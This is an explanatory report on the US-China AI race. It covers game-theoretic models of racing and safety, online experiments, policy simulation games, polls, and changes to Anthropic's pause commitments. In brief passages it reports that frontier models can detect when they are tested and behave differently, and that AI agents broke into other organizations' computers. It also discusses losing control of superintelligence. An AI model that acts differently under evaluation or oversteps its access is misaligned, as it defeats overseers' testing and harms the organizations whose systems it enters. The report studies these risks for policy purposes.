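Critics of Trump's policy argue that when the United States stays away from international bodies, China takes its place. The White House answers that most of these bodies should not exist. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A more practical reply is that an agreement can do little to control the most capable models if the country that builds them is not part of it.

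The record since 2023 mostly supports the practical reply. The Paris statement, the UN panel and WAICO have not required an American developer to change a model. China likewise stayed out of the American declaration on military AI and the Seoul blueprint, so the dozens of governments that joined gained no leverage over the Chinese armed forces. Biden had to get the promise on nuclear decisions from Xi directly.

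An international agreement can matter even before it binds frontier developers. A country that buys AI for its police or schools may adopt the definitions and tests of whichever organization offers it training. WAICO intends to offer such training, and the United States has no seat there from which to object to the material. Governments could also come to look to the UN panel for an agreed account of AI's risks. Americans still take part in the ISO committee and in many companies' technical groups, so the United States is more absent from the diplomacy than from the engineering work.

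It is too early to measure this loss, because WAICO's members have had only a few months to act. Better evidence than the number of members would be a procurement rule or test that several governments adopted from WAICO and that American companies then had to follow. The terms of joining might also matter if a later American president wanted to join. The United States had no part in choosing WAICO's seat or settling its founding agreement, and members could write many of its working rules before an American delegation arrived.

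## What mathematical models say about racing and safety

Amodei wants American companies to use part of their lead to be more cautious. Whether a developer in a race would do so depends on its incentives. Since 2013, researchers have studied those incentives with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. They describe a simplified race and look for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The results depend heavily on how researchers describe the race, and researchers disagree about whether a close rival makes the race more dangerous.

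### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for every team with probability 1 − *s*.

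A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is hostility, or how much a team minds a rival's win. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will overtake if:

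*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it settles at:

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If hostility falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while hostility stays at 1 has the same effect.

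People on both sides of the argument about AI leadership can use this formula. Anthropic wants to raise Δ, the lead, while those who favor talks and trust-building want to lower *e*, hostility. But widening the lead can also raise hostility. If chip controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise hostility from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. Widening the lead by half does not improve safety if it also raises hostility by half.

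The formula also describes a leader that gives up its entire lead for safety. When safety is below 1, the leader's safety exceeds the follower's by exactly Δ, and the two finish almost level. The leader accepts this because the model doesn't reward winning by a wider margin. A government that expects its influence to grow with its lead, or that thinks, like Sacks, that every month counts, would keep some of the lead and choose less safety. So Δ/*e* is closer to an upper limit on the safety a lead can provide than to a forecast of the safety it will provide.

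Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study how companies could lower *e* by promising in advance to donate a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If they pledged half, and cared about those causes as much as their own profits, hostility would in effect be halved. The pledge would benefit them most when the race was most dangerous. But a company that won the race might become too powerful for a court to enforce its promise, which is the commitment problem again. The idea also suits companies better than governments, since a state can't easily donate half of a military advantage.

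### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his coauthors also asked whether rivals behave more safely if they know how strong the others are. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, and averaged the risk over all the races that could result. A high maximum means that skill usually matters more than cutting corners. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for two teams:

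| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Hostility 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The outcome is safest in both rows when teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was.

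In the other two columns, publishing capabilities is worse than secrecy in the first row but better in the second, where rivals are less hostile and skill matters less. Publishing can be worse because any two closely matched teams then cut corners, however strong they are. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too.

In this model the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck by making a state's chance of winning rise gradually with its lead in score. They call the steepness of this rise "decisiveness". When decisiveness is low, a state has little reason to cut corners because doing so barely improves its chances. When it is very high, the smallest advantage settles the race. They found that more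 decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes a race safer. In one example, with hostility of 0.9, secrecy is safer than open knowledge only when the race is decisive enough that a score advantage of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the American government hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. They think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.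 The launch publicly demonstrated what a close rival could do, and President Dwight Eisenhower responded by speeding up an American satellite program that he had not treated as urgent.

These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and the missile case is mainly evidence about how many weapons the United States built, not how carefully it built them. The atomic bomb is more relevant to safety. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the American government pressed on, but it can't be the whole explanation because, as the paper notes, Daniel Ellsberg found that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

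In the AI race between the United States and China, anyone can test the models on sale, but only a company's own staff know how good its unreleased models are. Publishing better measurements of the gap between the countries could calm a government that wrongly believes it is behind. But it could also show both governments that they are nearly level, which could make them race harder.

In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and his coauthors assumed that the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for example during a failed test. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect it less. When no state knows its capability, hostility is 0.9 and the loser's carelessness matters as much as the winner's, safety falls by up to 45 percent. In another version, they assumed that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy racing an autocracy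 then chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. If Amodei is right that Chinese developers would take more risks, this result implies that American companies would become less careful as well.

### Close and distant followers

In Armstrong's model, the leader is most careless when the follower is close behind. But in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a close race can sometimes be safer. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. Each state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning now, but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states.

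A follower with little chance of winning gives up or waits. A more capable follower may have a good chance of winning only if it deploys early. If hostility is high, it takes that risk, and the leader may then deploy sooner too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, so the danger to both falls. The paper compares this to a footrace in which level runners are less tempted to cheat than one who is slightly behind.

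When hostility is only moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up before deploying, and the risk rises as the gap closes, as the near-peer claim predicts. China has capable developers, and its models are several months behind, so whether a somewhat larger American lead would make it more cautious or more reckless may depend on how hostile the two governments are. Stafford and colleagues warn other countries against trying to help one side based on these results. Lowering hostility is a better choice in their model because it never increases the risk.

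They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with low hostility, the most powerful version of the technology has some chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Neither state uses this version if that chance is above 20 percent, but both always use the most powerful version they have if it is below about 17 percent. A discovery that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. A much larger reduction would make one less likely, because the technology would be safe enough even with both states using it.

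Bitter rivals may already be deploying the riskiest version, in which case even a small safety improvement helps. Sharing safety knowledge is therefore more likely to reduce the danger between enemies than between mildly competitive states. By this reasoning, Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would be useful if both countries were going to release their strongest models anyway, but less useful if fear of an accident was holding one of them back.

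*The IAEA Solution* examines another option for the leader, a pact in which it shares some technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a different kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement. It resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### When two states would both pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two self-interested states would both halt a race to superintelligence. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of them hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

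In one model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions but can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to very careful development than to stopping for good.

The frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is:

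*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the frontrunner's lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If Δ/σ is 1, the frontrunner has a 0.73 chance of winning, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by exp(*B*), where *B* is the boost from racing. If *B* is 1, this factor is about 2.7, so the frontrunner's chance of winning rises to 0.88 if it alone races and falls to 0.50 if the laggard alone races.

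A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, is similar to Armstrong's hostility. Suppose that *W* is 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both states pause, the laggard can expect 0.27, its chance of winning. If it races alone, it can expect:

0.50 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is better than 0.27 if *C* is below about 2.1. The frontrunner expects 0.73 from a mutual pause, and from racing alone it expects:

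0.88 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is better than 0.73 only if *C* is below about 0.1. The laggard is therefore the first to be tempted to race, because racing alone nearly doubles its chance of winning, while the frontrunner already had a good chance. A mutual pause holds only if a catastrophe is at least 2.1 times as bad as a safe win is good.

If the laggard does race, the frontrunner may still prefer to pause. Pausing is worth 0.50 − 0.075*C* to it and racing is worth 0.62 − 0.15*C*, so it keeps pausing if *C* is above about 1.6. When *C* is between 1.6 and 2.1, the frontrunner is careful while the laggard races. The size of the lead changes these limits:

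| Lead (Δ/σ) | Both racing is stable if *C* is below | Both pausing is stable if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

A larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause but the laggard less willing, because a state that will probably lose a careful race has little to lose by breaking the pause. The first effect supports Amodei's view that a lead gives democracies room to slow down. The second counts against Anthropic's expectation that talks with China would go best while the United States was far ahead. A smaller prize would help more than a larger lead. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 in the middle row, a mutual pause holds once *C* is above about 1.2.

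When the rivals are equal and *C* is between 1.1 and 3.9, each would pause if it expected the other to pause and race if it expected the other to race, so they could get stuck in a race that neither wants. Governments could escape it through inspections or other evidence of each other's conduct, but at lower values of *C* they would cheat even if they trusted each other.

Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people consider losing control of AI more dangerous than they used to. They cite open letters, polls, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence of the value governments give *C*. The polls are mainly of Americans, who don't decide Chinese policy, and Trump has since rejected many of the limits that such concern might have produced. The model also gives both states the same *C*, but a government that is confident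 it can control superintelligence may race even if the other is terrified of losing control.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The same belief gives rivals a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. An AI powerful enough to defeat another great power might also be too powerful for its developers to control, especially if they built it in a hurry. Even if the developers could control it, the few people in charge could use it to dominate their own country. These dangers grow with the expected advantage, so a state that races to become more secure may become less secure.

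On this view, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to keep a promise to stop unless someone enforces it. In the table above, equal rivals face a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.1 and a trust dilemma when it is between 1.1 and 3.9. Which one describes the real race depends on how bad governments think losing control would be.

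The argument is strongest against people who expect the most from superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI will be an important but ordinary technology has no reason to fear a preventive attack or a machine that nobody can control. Someone who believes that careful engineers can solve the control problem may still fear an attack but dismiss the danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman give both governments a reason to stop together, which is different from a reason for one to stop alone. If only the United States stopped, it would avoid causing a disaster itself but would still be exposed to one that China caused.

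### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled a large population of developers who copy whichever behavior earns the most. Pairs of developers race for a prize. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones but have a probability *r* of losing everything in a setback. If the prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way, a simple comparison shows when regulation is useful.

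Count payoffs as a share of the prize, adjusted for how fast a developer gets it. Two safe developers get ½ each. Two unsafe developers get ½ × *v*(1 − *r*) each. So developers as a group do better when all are safe if:

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth *v*(1 − *r*), and the safe one gets nothing. If half the population is safe and half unsafe, safe behavior spreads only if ½ is more than 1½ × *v*(1 − *r*), which means:

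*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds for the probability of a setback are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, setbacks are so likely that developers choose safety without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would all do better if everyone chose safety, but competition leads them not to, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, developers lose more from a rule that slows everyone down than from the setbacks it prevents.

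In a long race, developers earn more from their work along the way than from the distant prize, so safe behavior often spreads without much help. Han and colleagues also found conditions in which developers were too cautious and a government could make them better off by encouraging risk. They conclude that a regulator has to know how long the race will last. In this model, developers are most likely to need rules in a short race, yet the belief that a decisive prize is only a few years away is a common reason for opposing rules.

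The lower limit may be too high because it counts only the developers' gains and losses. In the basic version of the model, only the careless developer suffers the setback. The results also hold when the developers share the damage, but a serious AI accident would hurt people outside the race too. Counting those people would make regulation worthwhile at values of *r* well below 0.33.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

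In most of these models, the first state to build the decisive AI wins and the race ends, so the loser's carelessness no longer matters. So far, though, companies have released one AI model after another, and followers have usually caught up within months. If this continues, a follower loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks, but the leader's caution also protects people for less time. According to Roussel and his coauthors, a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2026) includes what states earn before the race ends.

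The race might also end when the follower gives up. Stafford and his coauthors did not model this, but they expect both sides would cut the most corners just before that point, because a small gain could then decide whether the race continued. If so, a growing American lead could make the race more dangerous for a while before making it safer.

A single number, Δ, represents everything that puts one side ahead, but the real gap depends on what is measured. A government that wrongly believes it is behind may take risks to catch up, as the Americans did in 1957. The formula Δ/*e* implies that a longer lead allows more safety, but nobody knows how to convert months into Δ, so we can't use it to work out whether a seven-month lead is enough for a safety level of 0.1 or 0.9.

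The models also assume that developers know how much safety slows them down. In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only *k* units, the same reasoning would give *s* = Δ/(*ke*), so halving *k* would do as much good as doubling the lead. Some precautions may not slow developers at all, because customers also want AI that does what they ask. Others may be impossible at any speed if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Developers may not even know how safe their AI is. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier AI models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A company that overestimates its own safety will take more risk than it intends, whatever its lead.

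Finally, most of these models treat each country as a single player. But in the United States, several private companies compete with each other, and a president may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away. Adding players usually increases the risk in Armstrong's model. If hostility is 1, maximum capability is 2 and all players know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two players to 67 percent with five.

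Δ is the gap between the first team and the second, whatever their nationality, so a country's lead over its rival can overstate how much time its top company has for safety work. If the best American company is twelve months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, it has one month to use for safety. It can use the other eleven only if the American companies agree to slow down together or their government makes them. Amodei's argument about the national lead therefore depends on his second step, common limits among companies in democracies, however wide the lead over China is.

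## What experiments, simulation games and surveys show

In mathematical models of racing, people weigh risks and rewards consistently. Researchers use experiments and simulation games to see what people actually do in mock races, and surveys to ask voters how much safety they would give up for a lead.

### An experiment with a small AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analyzed the choices of 338. Of the 338, about 44 percent were from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland.

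In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the rival 0.6. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so neither player knew which round would be the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

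Only the winner then risked a "setback", which meant losing everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the player's group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general taste for gambling would affect the choice. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after the first results surprised them, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

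The rules may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. These are the points a player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length under the rules, against a rival who always chose Safe:

| Number of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Even in the 90 percent group, a player can win the whole prize at little risk by choosing Unsafe once. The high maximum risk punishes a player who always cuts corners but hardly deters one who does so once to get ahead. The rival can respond by choosing Unsafe too.

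### Responding to a rival and falling behind

Players seemed to respond to each other. When a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds of switching to Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han consider this their most reliable finding.

However, the effect was weaker in the analysis planned in advance, which allowed some pairs to be less safe than others throughout the race. Two players who have both chosen Unsafe for several rounds will look as if each is copying the other's last move, even if something earlier in the race set the pattern. In this analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to only about 57 percent, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

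The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, enough to lower a 56 percent chance to about 49 percent. This result was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Overall, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves a player forward faster.

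Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that the laggard will be tempted to race first, and the players who fell behind after choosing Safe fit that prediction. But the experiment gave them another reason to choose Unsafe. A player too far behind to win could not suffer a setback, so Unsafe paid more per round. Some of these players may have been collecting a few extra points at no risk instead of taking a desperate gamble. Real AI development differs from the experiment in this respect, because a developer in second place can still cause an accident.

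The results fit Han's earlier model of regulation less well. In that model, at the speeds used in this experiment, safe behavior spreads without regulation only when the chance of a setback is above 78 percent, yet the 60 and 90 percent groups behaved alike. One reason may be that developers in the model never mix safe and unsafe work, whereas most people in the experiment presumably did and so faced a lower risk. The researchers then built a new model that included players who copy their rival's last move, and it reproduced the general pattern. Since they designed it after seeing the data, it still needs testing on new players.

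If people do copy their rivals, showing each side that the other is being careful could make both safer. Unlike governments, the players saw every choice their rival made. They also had at most a few pounds at stake and could harm only themselves, so the experiment can't show how much danger an official would accept on behalf of everyone else.

The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can't separate how much of the Unsafe play came from racing and how much from the higher pay. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, funded Han, but he and his coauthor reported plainly that their main predictions had failed.

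### Simulation games with officials and experts

Simulation games can use more realistic players and decisions. In "Intelligence Rising", teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They decide what to research, what to deploy and whether to make agreements while facilitators introduce new technologies and crises. By 2024 the organizers had run 43 games over about four years, with players from government, industry and universities.

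Racing between teams often made these games unstable, and the facilitators thought cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Computer security also mattered a lot, because a team that had fallen behind could try to steal a rival's work.

These patterns come mainly from the facilitators' experience of running the games, which is a poor basis for estimating how often real governments would cooperate. The designers also decided how dangerous the technology would be, so if their rules make uncontrolled AI likely to cause a disaster, teams that cooperate on safety will tend to do better. Players can learn from such a game how a race might go wrong, but its outcomes aren't evidence that AI is that dangerous.

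*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organization, in which participants advised the US president. In the scenario, American intelligence first reported that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks, within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for help.

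Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. Many wanted more investment in AI and looser energy regulations, and some considered giving companies access to classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

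The same news therefore led people to opposite recommendations, depending on which danger they thought was greater. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, where officials would normally raise objections, so this is some evidence for the racing claim. But the exercise didn't assign beliefs at random, so someone who already distrusted China might have been more inclined both to believe in a lasting advantage and to favor an aggressive response.

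No team played China in these runs, so participants could recommend an agreement, but nobody could accept it, reject it or cheat on it. The exercise is better evidence of how Americans might argue in a crisis than of how often the two countries would cooperate.

By October 2025, RAND had used the same approach to run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with over 1,400 hours of play, according to Rich Girven. Each exercise lasted two hours, which implies about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Repeating a scenario shows how widely players' decisions vary, but it doesn't make the scenario more realistic, and players know that their decisions have no real consequences.

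In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, ran a simulation called *Red Kraken*. Republican and Democratic members of two House committees played the American side in a cyber crisis set in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side.

An AI agent can play China without relying on an American's idea of how Chinese leaders think, but one trained largely on past attacks will probably be good at attacking, and we learn little from it about what Chinese leaders would concede to avoid a crisis. Human players can err in the other direction. After a different exercise about an AI race, one participant thought the China player had been too timid and should have pushed harder for an early deal. In both kinds of game, the Americans are responding to a guess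 about China, so the results can't establish how China would respond to a larger American lead.

### How Americans weigh safety against speed

Most Americans polled want their country to be ahead in AI, but they also want safety rules that might slow it down. In spring 2025 Gallup ran a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Seventy-nine percent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

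SCSP would have had little reason to design a poll that made safety rules look more popular than speed, so its sponsorship makes the result more convincing. But the question asked people to accept slower development, which is easier than accepting a Chinese lead. Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted. Some respondents might have been thinking of personal data protection, which would do little to slow a frontier developer.

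Gallup and SCSP ran another survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. The main findings Gallup highlighted covered how people use and learn about AI, so they don't show whether views on the trade-off have changed.

Other pollsters have mentioned China directly. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found in March 2025 that 62 percent of voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if innovation slowed, while 20 percent wanted fewer rules. In the same survey, 65 percent thought it was worth trying to preserve the American lead over China. In April 2026 the firm asked voters to choose between these goals, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents.

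This is the most direct evidence that voters would give up some of the lead for safety. However, the question did not specify how far behind the United States would fall or what China would do with its lead. A voter might accept being a month behind but not two years.

The poll reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, is weaker evidence. More people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology, but someone can hold both views. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents artists and others whose work AI threatens, paid for the poll.

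In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger AI rules, polled 1,040 Americans and offered them a middle option between holding AI back and letting companies develop it freely. TIME reported that most chose this option, development with guardrails. Sixty-three percent also wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. Voters who want safety rules at home may therefore also want to slow China down, as Amodei does.

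### Why question wording matters

The share of Americans who seem to care about leading in AI depends on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, while 22 percent considered it not too or not at all important. The 43 percent is much lower than Gallup's 79 percent, but it counts only people who chose one of the two strongest answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0 to 10, and men and older people tended to give higher ratings.

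Many Americans also seem to think their country is doing worse than the measurements show. Pew found that about three times as many people thought China was more advanced as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 22 percent thought the United States was falling behind other countries and 12 percent thought it was moving ahead. Support for safety rules therefore doesn't come only from people who believe America has a comfortable lead.

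Fear of foreign AI may still affect which rules people support. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall found that 87 percent of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States. Someone with this fear might want better security at AI companies but fewer limits on military AI, and a single survey question about "safety" would not distinguish between these two preferences.

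### Messages about a race with China

If talk of a race persuades people to give up safety rules, support for those rules should fall after they hear it. America's New Majority Project, a conservative campaign group, asked voters about the speed of AI development before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent, though half of voters still preferred limits.

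The poll suggests that the China argument can change some minds, but it probably exaggerates the effect. It asked the same people twice, before and after they heard an argument for one side. Some may have guessed what the pollster wanted, and no comparison group answered twice without hearing the argument. Voters also didn't hear the other side's reply, which they would in a real political debate.

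An older experiment avoided the first of these problems by randomly assigning people different messages. In 2018 researchers showed some of 2,000 Americans a short message about competition with China in AI, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of the messages barely changed people's answers, but one about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. People who read that message were also more likely to think the country had to choose between investing and cooperating.

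A warning about racing had more effect than a call to stay ahead, but this doesn't mean calls to stay ahead never work. Many people may already have agreed with the call, and one paragraph is very different from years of speeches and news coverage. The researchers asked about military spending, not safety rules for companies, and few people in 2018 had used anything like today's AI. In a new experiment, researchers could show random groups a message about China, a message about safety or no message, and then ask all of them about the same specific rule.

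### Chinese opinion and government decisions

There is little comparable evidence from China. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, published a 2024 survey of students at Peking and Tsinghua, two of China's top universities. About 85 percent agreed that the government should regulate AI, and 6 percent disagreed. These students may later run Chinese AI companies or ministries, but they are not typical of the Chinese public.

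The question also did not mention slower development or an American lead, so its result can't be compared with Gallup's. Even among Americans, answers about regulation vary widely. The Jamestown article cites a November 2022 poll in which 82 percent of Americans supported government regulation of AI, and a January 2023 poll in which 55 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate it the way drugs are regulated. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. The second question named a particular kind of regulation, which gave people more to object to.

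Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to say that their government should stay out of something. Even sincere answers wouldn't show how China would behave in a race, because a government can regulate what chatbots tell the public while pushing its companies to catch up with American ones.

American voters have more power over their government, but most don't choose a president because of AI policy. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, even though polls found majority support for safety rules both before and after his heavy promotion of the race. A politician can also satisfy a general wish for safety with a weak rule, since few voters will know whether it affects the most dangerous models. The polls weaken one excuse for racing, that the public would never accept safety rules that slowed American AI.

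## How AI companies and governments have treated safety under rivalry

Some of what AI companies and governments have done under competition supports the racing claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written policies that let them take fewer precautions when competitors do, and Trump has kept American rules light to stay ahead of China. But in 2026 both companies slowed some of their work, mostly after their AI agents broke into other organizations' computers.

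### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need before building more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models improved faster than the safeguards. The promise applied even if no other company paused.

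Anthropic dropped an earlier safety commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy separates the safety measures Anthropic will take by itself from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Of the industry-wide measures, the company wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

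In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The appendix does not define "significant". If every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, and to delay its own work until it can.

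Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation the near-peer claim is about. The bar for "highly capable" is also high. By July 2026, the term meant roughly that Anthropic's models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress.

In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises did not cover. However, this only leaves open the option of pausing, which competitors can rely on much less than a promise when judging whether Anthropic will slow down.

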